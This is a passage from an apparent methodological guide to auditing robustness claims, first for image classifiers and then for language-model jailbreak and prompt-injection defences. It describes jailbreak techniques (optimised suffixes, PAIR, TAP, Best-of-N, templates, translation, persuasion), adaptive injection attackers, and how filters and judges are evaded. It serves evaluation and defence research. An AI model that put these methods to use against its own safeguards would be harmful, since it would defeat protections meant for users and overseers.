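An unstable baseline can hide a real gain or exaggerate it, depending on the attack used. At the settings in the first table, regular TRADES runs averaged 24.40% under PGD-10 and 20.09% under AutoAttack, while unstable runs averaged 27.63% and 12.92%. Suppose a new defence scores 27% under PGD-10 and 23% under AutoAttack. It beats the regular average by 2.6 and 2.9 points, respectively. Compared with the unstable average, it is 0.6 points lower under PGD-10 and 10.1 points higher under AutoAttack. A researcher who compared it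 with an unstable run using only PGD-10 might abandon a useful idea, and one who used only AutoAttack might claim more than three times the real improvement.

To find out when the problem begins, Li and colleagues measured whether PGD had finished its search. Their measure, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC), is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\ \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

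Here x is the original image and $x^k$ is the image after k attack steps. The formula uses the gradient at $x^k$ to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. A value near zero means the attack can raise the loss little further by following the gradient, and a large value means it stopped too early. In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102 while accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. FOSC cannot detect every kind of masking, because it is also zero when the gradient has vanished, as happens with a saturated softmax.

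In the same run, the network sometimes classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the training attack was making images easier to classify. The gradient of TRADES's penalty term spiked when the instability began, while the gradient of the ordinary loss stayed fairly steady. Li and colleagues suggest that the penalty is responsible, because a network can reduce it by becoming hard for the training attack to search. Logit pairing has a similar penalty and weakness, which makes the explanation plausible, but they did not test it by changing the penalty alone.

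Some unstable runs recovered without help after a difficult batch of images caused an unusually large weight update. The proposed remedy imitates this by checking FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, adding random noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. It also does not save checkpoints from epochs with a high FOSC. With the same seeds that had produced unstable runs, networks trained this way averaged 19.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost the same as regular runs. Raising β or the batch size also reduces instability but changes the baseline.

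### Reproducing the published figure

Before using a retrained baseline for comparison, an auditor should reproduce its originally published accuracy with the same dataset, architecture, budget and attack. Carlini gives similar advice in his critique of DEEPSEC, where the methods he examined already had correct public versions. The Sabre baseline would have failed this check by about 60 points. An unlucky seed could not explain a gap that large, and a reviewer could have seen it from the published table alone.

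Smaller gaps should be judged with a tolerance, because even Pang and colleagues' careful copies of TRADES scored about a point above or below the published network. A difference of one or two points may come from minor details of the training recipe, and an auditor who wants to claim a gain of that size needs to identify those details first.

An audit may need settings with no published figure, such as a shorter training attack or another dataset. The auditor can first reproduce the published result at its original settings, then change one setting at a time. This would also test the explanation from Sabre's creators. If their training code reached about 90% with 40 steps and 30% with seven, the number of steps would be the cause. If it stayed near 30% with 40 steps, the cause would be the code or another setting.

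If others have broken a baseline defence, the auditor has to reproduce its original result, then run the strongest published attack on it and use that score in the comparison. The first step is not enough on its own because a correct copy of defensive distillation should again resist nearly every attempt by the 2015 attack while offering no protection.

A baseline score that is too high also needs investigation. The unstable TRADES network in the first table beat the regular one by 4.31 points under PGD-10, and an auditor could mistake that for a successful reproduction with a slightly lucky score. Training a few more copies is likely to reveal the fault only if it is common. Three runs have a 97% chance of including at least one unstable network if seven runs in ten are unstable, but only a 27% chance if one in ten is. The auditor should therefore run AutoAttack on the exact network that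 will serve as the baseline, even if other copies have already passed.

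## Tests that show whether an attack was strong enough

An auditor can test an attack separately from the defence by running it on a problem whose answer is already known. If the attack fails to find that answer, its score for the new defence is unreliable.

### Checks with a known right answer

Carlini and colleagues list several relationships that must hold in any sound evaluation. An auditor can check them without knowing how the defence works.

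| Check | Why it must hold | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget never lowers the attack's success rate | Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one | A fault in the attack, such as settings that suit only one budget |
| An iterative attack beats a one-step attack | It can correct its course after each step | A coding error, a bad step size or misleading gradients |
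| A white-box attack beats a black-box attack | An attacker who knows the network can do everything that a black-box attacker can | Gradient masking |
| A white-box attack beats random noise | Random noise uses no knowledge of the network | A stalled search |
| Accuracy reaches zero at a large enough budget | The attacker can turn any image into one from another class | An attack that does not work in this set-up |

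The last check gives exact limits. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image solid grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so on ten equally common classes it is right at most 10% of the time. Sabre's score at that budget was therefore impossible. At a budget of 1 the attacker can submit any image, and accuracy should be zero. MNIST has a similar limit under the ℓ2 norm. Half of all digits lie within a distance of 9 of some image with a different label, so any claim that a typical digit withstands larger changes must be false.

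If an iterative attack does worse than a one-step attack, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the attack's loss at each step for a single image. The loss should improve at nearly every step. If it jumps back and forth, a smaller step size may help.

Average scores can hide a failure of the white-box check. Suppose that a gradient attack breaks images 1 to 60 out of a hundred, and a black-box attack breaks images 41 to 90. The gradient attack looks stronger, but it missed 30 images that have adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks image by image and counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If $c_a(x)$ is 1 when the network still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise, then for n images

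$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \min_a c_a(x) \ \le\ \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_x c_a(x)$$

In this example, the left side is 10% and the right side is 40%. Both are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the left side is the better estimate because it is lower.

One suggested test with random noise is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. If even one change succeeds on an image that the main attack failed to break, the main attack can be improved.

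Passing these checks is weaker evidence than failing them. For example, black-box attacks work badly on networks that make random choices, so even a weak gradient attack can outperform them. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. Some useless defences would probably pass every item, and the evaluation of PGD adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, did not cover them all.

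### Running the attack for longer

An auditor can check whether an attack ran for enough iterations by doubling the number until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 usually level off within 100 to 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though the attack on at least one defence needed a million. This check would have shown that the published evaluation of adversarial logit pairing used too few iterations.

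The step size should stay the same as the number of steps grows. If an auditor doubles the number of steps but halves their size, the attack can move no further than before.

An accuracy curve that stays flat as steps are added does not prove that the attack is strong. When a saturated softmax makes every gradient zero, PGD stays at its starting point whether it runs for 20 steps or 10,000, so accuracy does not change. The doubling check detects searches that stopped too early, but not searches that never moved or went in the wrong direction.

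### Calibration on known defences

An auditor can calibrate attack code by running it on two of the controls. A defence of known robustness exposes an attack that exceeds its budget, and a defence known to be broken exposes one that is too weak. Results from Grefenstette and colleagues show why an auditor needs both. They attacked ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, singly and in pairs whose predictions they averaged. Their PGD attack used Adam, an adaptive update rule, instead of the usual sign step. The last column gives accuracy on adversarial images made in advance by attacking other networks.

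| Network | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 500 steps | Transferred images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 9% | 4% | 26% |
| Two ordinary networks | 38% | 2% | 22% |
| One adversarially trained network | 45% | 44% | 81% |
| Two networks adversarially trained together | 52% | 52% | 85% |

An auditor who checked the 20-step attack only on the adversarially trained network would have found nothing wrong, since 480 more steps lowered that network's accuracy by just one point. But the 20-step attack overstated the accuracy of the averaged pair of ordinary networks by at least 36 points. After 20 steps, the pair appeared to be 29 points more accurate than a single ordinary network, but after 500 steps it was two points less accurate.

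The transferred images would also have exposed the problem. They reduced the ordinary pair's accuracy to 22%, while the 20-step white-box attack reduced it only to 38%, so the black-box attack was stronger than the white-box one.

Extra steps helped some attacks more than others. After 500 steps, the usual sign-step version still left the ordinary pair at 13% accuracy and the single ordinary network at 16%. On the adversarially trained network, its result was within two points of the other attack's. An attack can therefore give a nearly correct estimate of a robust network's accuracy but clearly overestimate an undefended network's.

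However, calibration is limited because there may be no broken defence that obstructs an attack the way the new one does. Carlini and colleagues also suggest building deliberately vulnerable networks, and a later test builds one from the new defence itself.

### A network with a planted adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes the binarization test, which alters a defended network so that it has only two classes and an adversarial example certainly exists for each tested image. If the attack used in the original evaluation cannot find these examples, it is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

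Most classifiers consist of a long series of layers, $f^*$, that turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer that turns the features into logits. The test keeps $f^*$ and replaces the final layer. For each test image $x_c$, it works as follows:

1. Draw 999 random points well inside the perturbation budget around $x_c$, and one point $x_b$ at a corner of the allowed region, where every pixel has changed by the full ε.
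2. Pass all these points, and $x_c$ itself, through $f^*$ to obtain their features.
3. Train a new linear layer g that puts $x_c$ and the inner points in class 0 and $x_b$ in class 1. If g cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Rescale g so that its logits cover the same range as those of the original network.
5. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from $x_c$, and record whether it finds any point in class 1.

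The altered network is $h(x) = g(f^*(x))$, and by construction

$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \|x_b - x_c\|_\infty = \varepsilon$$

so $x_b$ is an adversarial example within the budget. The share of images on which the attack succeeds is its test score, which should be 1. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95 and used 512 CIFAR-10 images. With that many images, the sampling error near the pass mark is about one point.

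The test keeps $f^*$ so that anything in those layers that obstructs the attack on the original network also obstructs it in the test. It also matches the range of the logits so that a saturated softmax stays saturated. However, the test cannot reproduce every failure. Very small logits, which GAIRAT seems to have, weaken PGD only when there are several wrong classes. The test's two-class network has only one, so an attack with this weakness could still pass.

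Defences with a detector, which rejects suspicious images, need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example. But an attack that ignores the detector might pass this version, because a detector built for the original task may seldom reject anything in the new one. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

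### Results of the planted-example test

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences.

The remaining two failures led to new attacks that broke the defences. One defence, from Sarkar and colleagues (2021), had a test score of 0.04. Its evaluation code had left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, so the network changed while the attack was running. Freezing those layers and raising PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and cut robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. The other defence was a detector that the original attack did not try to evade. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that also tried to avoid detection scored 0.99 and reduced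 accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack tried to change the network's predicted label instead of pushing it away from the true label, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because the altered network classifies every starting image correctly. An auditor can avoid the error by counting an image as broken if the network misclassifies it without an attack.

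The other was the evaluation of Zhang and Wang's 2019 defence, which lost its lead under AutoAttack. Here the test was so easy that an attack could pass it without searching well. Zimmermann and colleagues also attack each altered network with random points, and for this defence the random attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points instead of 999. With 400 random points per image, as in their experiments, a 75% chance of success requires only about one point in 290 to be adversarial.

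There were also four defences for which a later attack had drastically reduced accuracy but still failed the test. Those defences remain broken, but the failed test means that a stronger attack might reduce their accuracy further. One of the four is mixup inference, so even the 1.4-point lead it kept after Tramèr and colleagues' attack may not be real.

Moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example makes the test harder, because it leaves fewer points in class 1 for the attack to find. Zimmermann and colleagues tried this with three attacks on one defence. The original PGD attack had left the defence with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.16% and FAB with 0.71%. As the test became harder, the test scores of PGD and Auto-PGD fell, while FAB's stayed at 1.

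One recommended procedure is to start with the hardest setting, make the test easier until the attack passes, and then check that the attack does much better than trying random points. This gives the tester a lot of freedom, because almost any attack passes an easy enough version. An auditor could instead fix the difficulty in advance, at a level where a known weak attack fails and a known strong one passes.

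All thirteen original evaluations had overstated robustness, so the study measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it rejects a good one. None of the thirteen defences was plain PGD adversarial training or TRADES. It would make sense to run the test on both the baseline and the new defence when auditing a claimed gain. A score near 1 on the baseline and 0.04 on the new defence would suggest that the attack misses far more adversarial examples on the new defence, which is how a false gain arises.

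### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) takes measurements while a gradient attack runs to find out why it fails, which a low test score does not show. The paper sorts failures by how they disrupt the search, including two kinds that nobody had described before, and provides code that checks for signs of these failures.

The first indicator checks whether the gradient of the attack's loss is zero or impossible to compute:

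$$\|\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\|_\infty = 0$$

The first test should catch a completely saturated softmax, or a processing step without a usable derivative. The second compares the loss at an image with the loss at several random points nearby. If the loss varies by more than a set threshold, it is too irregular for the gradient to be a reliable guide. k-Winners Take All should trigger this warning, because small changes to the image make its gradient jump.

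The repair depends on the warning. If the gradient is zero, evaluators can rescale the logits or use a substitute derivative. If the loss is irregular, they can average over nearby points. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application domains and used them to debug and improve existing evaluations.

These two indicators would probably not have caught GAIRAT's problem, because its gradients appear to have been nonzero and smooth but pointed in a poor direction. The indicators also apply only to gradient attacks, while the planted-example test works with any attack. An auditor could use the planted-example test to check whether an attack fails, then use the indicators to look for why.

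### Language-model agents as auditors

Most of these checks are easy to automate, but designing an attack for a particular defence is harder. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language-model agents do it. It contains 51 implementations of published image defences, taken from research code, and 24 exercise-like defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent receives the defence's code, a way to run it, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It can write and run its own programs, and must return altered images that fool the defence. An attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the clean ones.

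With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the exercise-like defences but only 13% of the real ones, although the detailed results list six successes out of 51 (about 12%) and one caption gives nine. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 21% of the real defences but only 54% of the exercises, so success on simplified code is a poor guide to success on research code.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues recorded how many of the 51 real defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each of the agent's four stages. The counts for the earlier stages involve some judgement.

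| Stage | Defences completed | Usual reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image in a standard format | 31 | Complicated processing of the input |
| Make the defence differentiable | 22 | A component without a simple derivative |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 | A gradient that points in a useless direction |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 | Masked gradients that the agent could not repair |

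Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had anything to attack. The agents were particularly bad with old software. None broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that this version lacks.

In one case, an agent wrote its own substitute for a missing derivative, which returned the sum of the image's pixels. That gradient is not zero, so the first indicator of attack failure would not have flagged it, but the one-step attack showed that it was useless.

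The success rates depend on how the benchmark defines success. A sound defence should keep more than half of its clean accuracy, so if the benchmark contains any sound defences, a perfect attacker would score below 100%. The definition is also too coarse for auditing a claimed gain. If a defence has 85% clean accuracy and 45% true robust accuracy, the benchmark records a failure whether an attack leaves 50% or 45%, but those five points could be the entire claimed gain.

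In the July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercise-like defences and 30% of the real ones. A combination of several agents broke 87% and 37%. There appear to be no published scores for models released in 2026, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

*Claudini* (2026) reports newer evidence from a related task, attacking language models. Its agents designed attacks that outperformed more than thirty earlier methods, and even tuning the settings of existing attacks in simple ways made them much stronger. The agents started with a library of earlier attacks and a working evaluation script, so they did not face the obstacle that stopped most attempts in AutoAdvExBench. An auditor could give agents the same advantage by requiring authors to submit a script that runs the whole defence on an image, with gradients where possible.

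For routine audits, an agent's success is much stronger evidence than its failure. The auditor can verify a success without trusting the agent, by checking that the altered images stay within the budget and that the unmodified defence misclassifies them. A failure is less informative. Suppose that 80 out of every 100 published defences are breakable and that agents break 37 of them, the best rate so far. Of the 63 that survive, 43 (68%) are still breakable. Surviving the agents would therefore lower the chance that a defence is breakable only from 80% to 68%, so a claim that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed by an expert.

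## Baseline defences and attack budgets for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak alters a harmful request so that the model answers it, and the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which this works. Papers on defences report a fall in this rate, much as papers on image classifiers report a rise in robust accuracy. But attackers of language models face no perturbation limit ε, and someone has to decide whether each answer counts as a success.

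### Four simple baselines

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted four defences from image research and tested them on open models with about seven billion parameters. They used a published attack that adds a meaningless-looking string to a harmful request.

A perplexity filter rejects improbable text. It averages the negative log-probability that a language model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) and rejects the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold T:

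$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) > T$$

A stricter version applies the same test to every stretch of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues set the threshold T just high enough to let through every harmful request in their collection without an added string. At most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the filter on each of five models. The plain version also rejected about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, and the stricter one about 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for a filter that simply blocks what it flags.

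The other three defences change the prompt or the training data rather than blocking prompts. In paraphrasing, another model (here ChatGPT) rewrites each prompt before the defended model receives it. Retokenisation randomly splits the text into smaller tokens than usual. Adversarial training adds harmful requests, paired with refusals, to the training data. The table gives attack success rates. Its last column is a control, in which the undefended model received the harmful requests without any attack.

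| Defence and model | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | No attack, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Paraphrasing, Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Paraphrasing, Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Retokenisation, Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% |
| Retokenisation, Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% |
| Retokenisation, Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| Adversarial training, Alpaca | 96% | 95% | 95% |

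Paraphrasing removed the attack's whole effect on Vicuna. On Alpaca there was almost no effect to remove, because the model answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Without the no-attack control, paraphrasing would seem to work on Vicuna and fail on Alpaca. If an author tested a new defence on Vicuna but took the paraphrasing baseline from Alpaca, the difference between the models alone could produce an apparent gain of 83 points. The attack was also useless as a test on Falcon, where it succeeded less often than the unaltered requests did.

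Jain and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model. Paraphrasing lowered the score by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Retokenisation lowered it from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. Adversarial training lowered Alpaca's score by about one point but gave it almost no protection.

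That result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general. Creating a single optimised attack string could take hours, so the training used harmful requests written by people instead. A language-model defence that beats this baseline has therefore beaten something much weaker than PGD adversarial training.

They also adapted the attack to the perplexity filter. The best version succeeded on 52% of requests without a filter, but only 32% of its prompts passed the stricter filter, so at most about a third could both pass and succeed. They showed with an example that an attacker with full knowledge of the paraphraser could get an attack string through it, but gave no success rate. They attributed the filter's good results partly to how weak text attacks were in 2023, and warned that attacks might get stronger.

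*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences with adaptive attacks. Their attacks reached success rates above 90%, where the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

Later work still uses some simple baselines, though it is unclear how consistently. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list perplexity filtering among the ways to screen a model's input. Ryo, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, report that their method balances robustness and usefulness better than their baseline defences do. *SmoothLLM*, which combines a model's answers to several randomly altered copies of a prompt, reports attack success below one percentage point. That rate alone does not show a gain, because the 2023 perplexity filter had already stopped at least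 99% of one kind of optimised attack. An auditor would need both defences' results on the same attacks and the share of ordinary requests that each one spoils.

### What takes the place of ε

A small ε makes sense for images because a slight change leaves the true label the same. But someone attacking a language model can rewrite a harmful request completely, and the change doesn't need to go unnoticed because people don't usually check the input. Jain and colleagues point out that only the model's maximum input length limits the length of an attack, and that this limit is too large to matter in practice.

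The length of the added text doesn't work well as a budget either. When Jain and colleagues adapted their attack to the perplexity filter, strings of 10 tokens succeeded more often than strings of 20 (52% against 32%). A longer string allows more possibilities, but the search can try only a limited number of them. They therefore proposed limiting how many times the attacker may run a model. Their own attack used 513,000 runs, divided between two models. Other researchers have counted effort differently.

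| Budget | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Answers that could count as a success for one request | The work of preparing each attempt |
| Turns or rounds | Chances to react to the model's earlier answers | Whether the model remembers those exchanges |
| Target calls | All answers obtained from the model under attack | Work done with other models |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations by all the models involved | The risk that the provider notices the attack |

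### Success after repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before. As with restarts of an image attack, k attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the probability of at least one success is

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63.4% for a hundred. An author who allows a hundred attempts against the baseline but only ten against the new defence will therefore report a gain of about 54 points even if the two defences are identical.

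Equal attack budgets remove this error, but the size of a real gain still depends on the budget. In a hypothetical example, a new defence halves an attack's chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.5%.

| Attempts per request | Baseline | New defence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 63.4% | 39.4% | 24.0 points |
| 500 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 7.5 points |

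All four gains describe the same defence, so reporting only one can mislead, as can reporting robust accuracy at a single ε. Plotting attack success against the number of attempts shows the whole pattern.

The formula applies to one request at a time. For n requests with different probabilities $p_i$, the expected success rate is the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

The average probability p that a single attempt succeeds is not enough to calculate how many requests an attacker will break with repeated attempts, because the result also depends on how p varies between requests. If every request has p = 1%, a hundred independent attempts succeed at least once on 63.4% of requests. If one request in ten has p = 10% and the rest can never succeed, the average p is still 1%, but a hundred attempts succeed at least once on only 10% of requests.

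Luo and Han's results show how large this difference can be. They sent 100 harmful requests to six models without any attack. On average, 22.67% of requests succeeded within five attempts and 36.83% within 80. If every request had the same p on every model, the result for five attempts would imply a p of 5%, and 98% of requests would have succeeded within 80. An auditor therefore can't test a defence with five attempts and use the formula to predict the result for 80.

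### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each must measure its quantity accurately. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another, a comparison that a larger sample wouldn't make fair.

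A 2023 study made the mistake of comparing the success rates of two attacks that sampled different numbers of answers from the same model. The attack with an 89% success rate sampled 392 answers to each request, and a separate scoring model chose which one to judge. The attack with a 31% success rate produced a single answer to each request. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent answers would succeed 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is more effective.

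This mistake is easy to miss because "attack success rate" has several meanings. Luo and Han list three: the share of all attempts that succeed, the share of requests on which any of N attempts succeeds, and the share on which any variant of an attack succeeds. With p = 1% and 100 attempts per request, the first rate is 1% and the second is 63.4%.

A simple control is to send the unaltered requests with the same budget as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks. They sampled 50 answers per request from the smallest Llama 2 chat model, and at least one answer succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the earlier comparison had reached 88% with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. The control in that comparison had used only one answer per request and reached 31%.

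The control also shows whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. Withstanding only attacks that do little or no better than unaltered requests is very weak evidence of robustness. In Luo and Han's comparison, one attack had an average success rate of 31% with 15 queries per request, against 30% for the unaltered requests. On GPT-4o, three attacks that ask the model to play a character all scored 0% with five queries, against 7% for the unaltered requests.

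### Sampling temperature

Repeated attempts help an attacker partly because a language model can answer the same request in different ways. To generate each token, the model divides its logits by the sampling temperature, turns them into probabilities with the softmax, and draws a token at random from those probabilities.

The sampling temperature uses the same formula as the loss temperature, but it changes the model's answers and not just an attack's search. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request gives nearly the same answer and extra attempts add little. At higher temperatures the answers vary more, so each attempt gives the attack another chance to succeed.

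Chouldechova and colleagues tested repeated sampling on Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful requests, taking 49 answers to each request at each of 49 sampling settings. The chance that a single answer succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but more requests had a small chance of success instead of practically none, and those chances added up over 49 attempts.

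A test with one answer per request can miss a difference between two temperatures that matters a great deal to an attacker who keeps trying. If an author tests a new defence at temperature 0 and the baseline at 1, with many attempts each, the baseline may look worse just because its answers vary more. Both models need the same sampling settings, preferably the ones users will have.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any attack, using a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models. No request succeeded with one answer each, but half succeeded with a hundred answers each, according to a language-model judge. They hypothesise that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out.

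### Rankings under equal budgets

Two 2026 studies compared different attacks at the same budget. They rank attacks and models, not defences, but they are still relevant to an auditor, who needs to know which attack is strongest at a given budget.

In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared 11 attacks, allowing each up to 100 calls to the target model per request. Every answer from the target counted as a call, including refusals and answers that an attack used only for preparation. Two of the attacks were TAP, which uses another language model to refine its prompts, and Best-of-N, which retries randomly altered versions of the request. On the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models, TAP had the higher success rate at five calls (60.5% to 43.5%), but Best-of-N had the higher rate at 100 calls (96.0% to 91.5%).

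The order also depended on the model. On GPT-4o, TAP led at 100 calls by 85.0% to 54.5%. A set of eight fixed templates, using at most eight calls, averaged 90.7% over five models, compared with 70.3% for TAP with up to 100 calls. More elaborate attacks are therefore not always stronger, and an auditor who used only TAP could badly underestimate how often a model fails.

He and colleagues chose to measure calls to the target model because anyone can count them, even when the model is available only over the internet. But an attack can make fewer of these calls by doing more work on other models, so the researchers report that work separately. No attack that relied on another model was the most efficient on both measures.

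Ehghaghi and colleagues compared attacks on a single scale, the estimated number of arithmetic operations performed by the attacked model, any helper model and the judge. They tested three attacks for up to ten steps. GCG is the gradient-based attack that Jain and colleagues had used, PAIR has another model rewrite the prompt after each answer, and JailBroken applies ready-made templates.

The choice of measure changed which attack came first on three of the nine models attacked directly. On those three, PAIR had the highest success rate after ten steps, but JailBroken needed less compute to succeed on half of the requests. The measures differ both in unit and in the point on the curve they describe, since success after ten steps is the end of the curve and success on half of the requests is an earlier point. Within each family of models, neither measure reversed the order of any two models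 under any attack.

Comparing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with additional safety training, tests that training as a defence. The table gives attack success rates after ten steps and the compute an attack needs to succeed on half of the requests, in trillions of operations per request.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Compute, original | Compute, safety-trained |
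|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| JailBroken | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | Half not reached | 189.0 |

Safety training appears to improve robustness by 23 points under PAIR and 3 points under JailBroken, but to reduce it by 31 points under GCG. The most successful attack on each model succeeds 98% of the time against the original model and 83% against the safety-trained one, a gain of 15 points. Under PAIR, the original model is more robust at small compute budgets, and the safety-trained model is more robust at larger ones.

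The GCG column needs particular caution because the attack ran for only ten steps, whereas Jain and colleagues ran it for 500. GCG's 36% on the original model may therefore reflect only the start of the search, and a longer run could change the comparison.

### Attackers that learn from earlier answers

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attacker learns nothing between them. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026; a different Jain) tested this assumption with 21 tasks in which a model has to process text that an attacker partly controls. In one task, the model drafts replies to support tickets and must never include a certain code. Another language model wrote the attacks and could react to the defending model's earlier answers, while the defending model started afresh each time.

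Across 945 trials, attacks succeeded in the first round 0–1% of the time, depending on the defending model. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of trials against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were still rising at the fifteenth round, so a longer test would probably have found more successful attacks.

These figures alone don't show that the attacker learned from its earlier attempts, because independent attempts that each succeed with probability 1.2% would also reach about 17% after 15 rounds. A separate control on three of the tasks shows that it did. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the answers to them succeeded in 13 of 36 trials. Without that history, it succeeded in none of 36, with the same 15 attempts per trial. The attacker's strength can therefore differ greatly between two evaluations that allow the same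 number of attempts.

In another control, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of trials when the defending model started afresh each round, but in 31.5% when it remembered earlier rounds. An author who tests the baseline without memory and the new defence with it could report a 26-point gain from this difference alone.

The same benchmark includes a simple defence, a paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradict it. With the same attacking model and tasks, adding this paragraph lowered the attack success rate from 40.7% to 25.9%. The rate fell to zero on two tasks but did not change on a task about protecting a password. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it is a useful baseline for more complicated defences against these attacks.

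Saved attacks are a poor substitute for new ones. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 67.2% worked again on the same model, but only 11.8% worked on the other models. As with transferred images, a defence that stops saved attacks may still fail against direct ones.

### Errors of automated judges

An image attack succeeds when the classifier gives the wrong label, which a program can check exactly. Some language-model tasks allow a similar check, such as whether a reply contains a forbidden code. Most harmful requests require a judgement about whether the answer really provides what the attacker asked for, and researchers usually have a program make it. The program can wrongly count an attack as a success or a failure, so the measured success rate may be above or below the true one. Error in an image evaluation, by contrast, always makes the model look more robust than it is.

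Nguyen and colleagues compared three judges. The first, a keyword judge, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third is a language model that rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The table gives success rates averaged over three models, except in the last row, which covers only Llama 2.

| Type of attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Language-model judge |
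|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack, 100 answers per request | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Of the eight attacks in the study, translation ranked first with the keyword judge and last with the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal phrase but gave no help either. No judge was always the strictest, because the classifier found no successes among the fictional scenarios.

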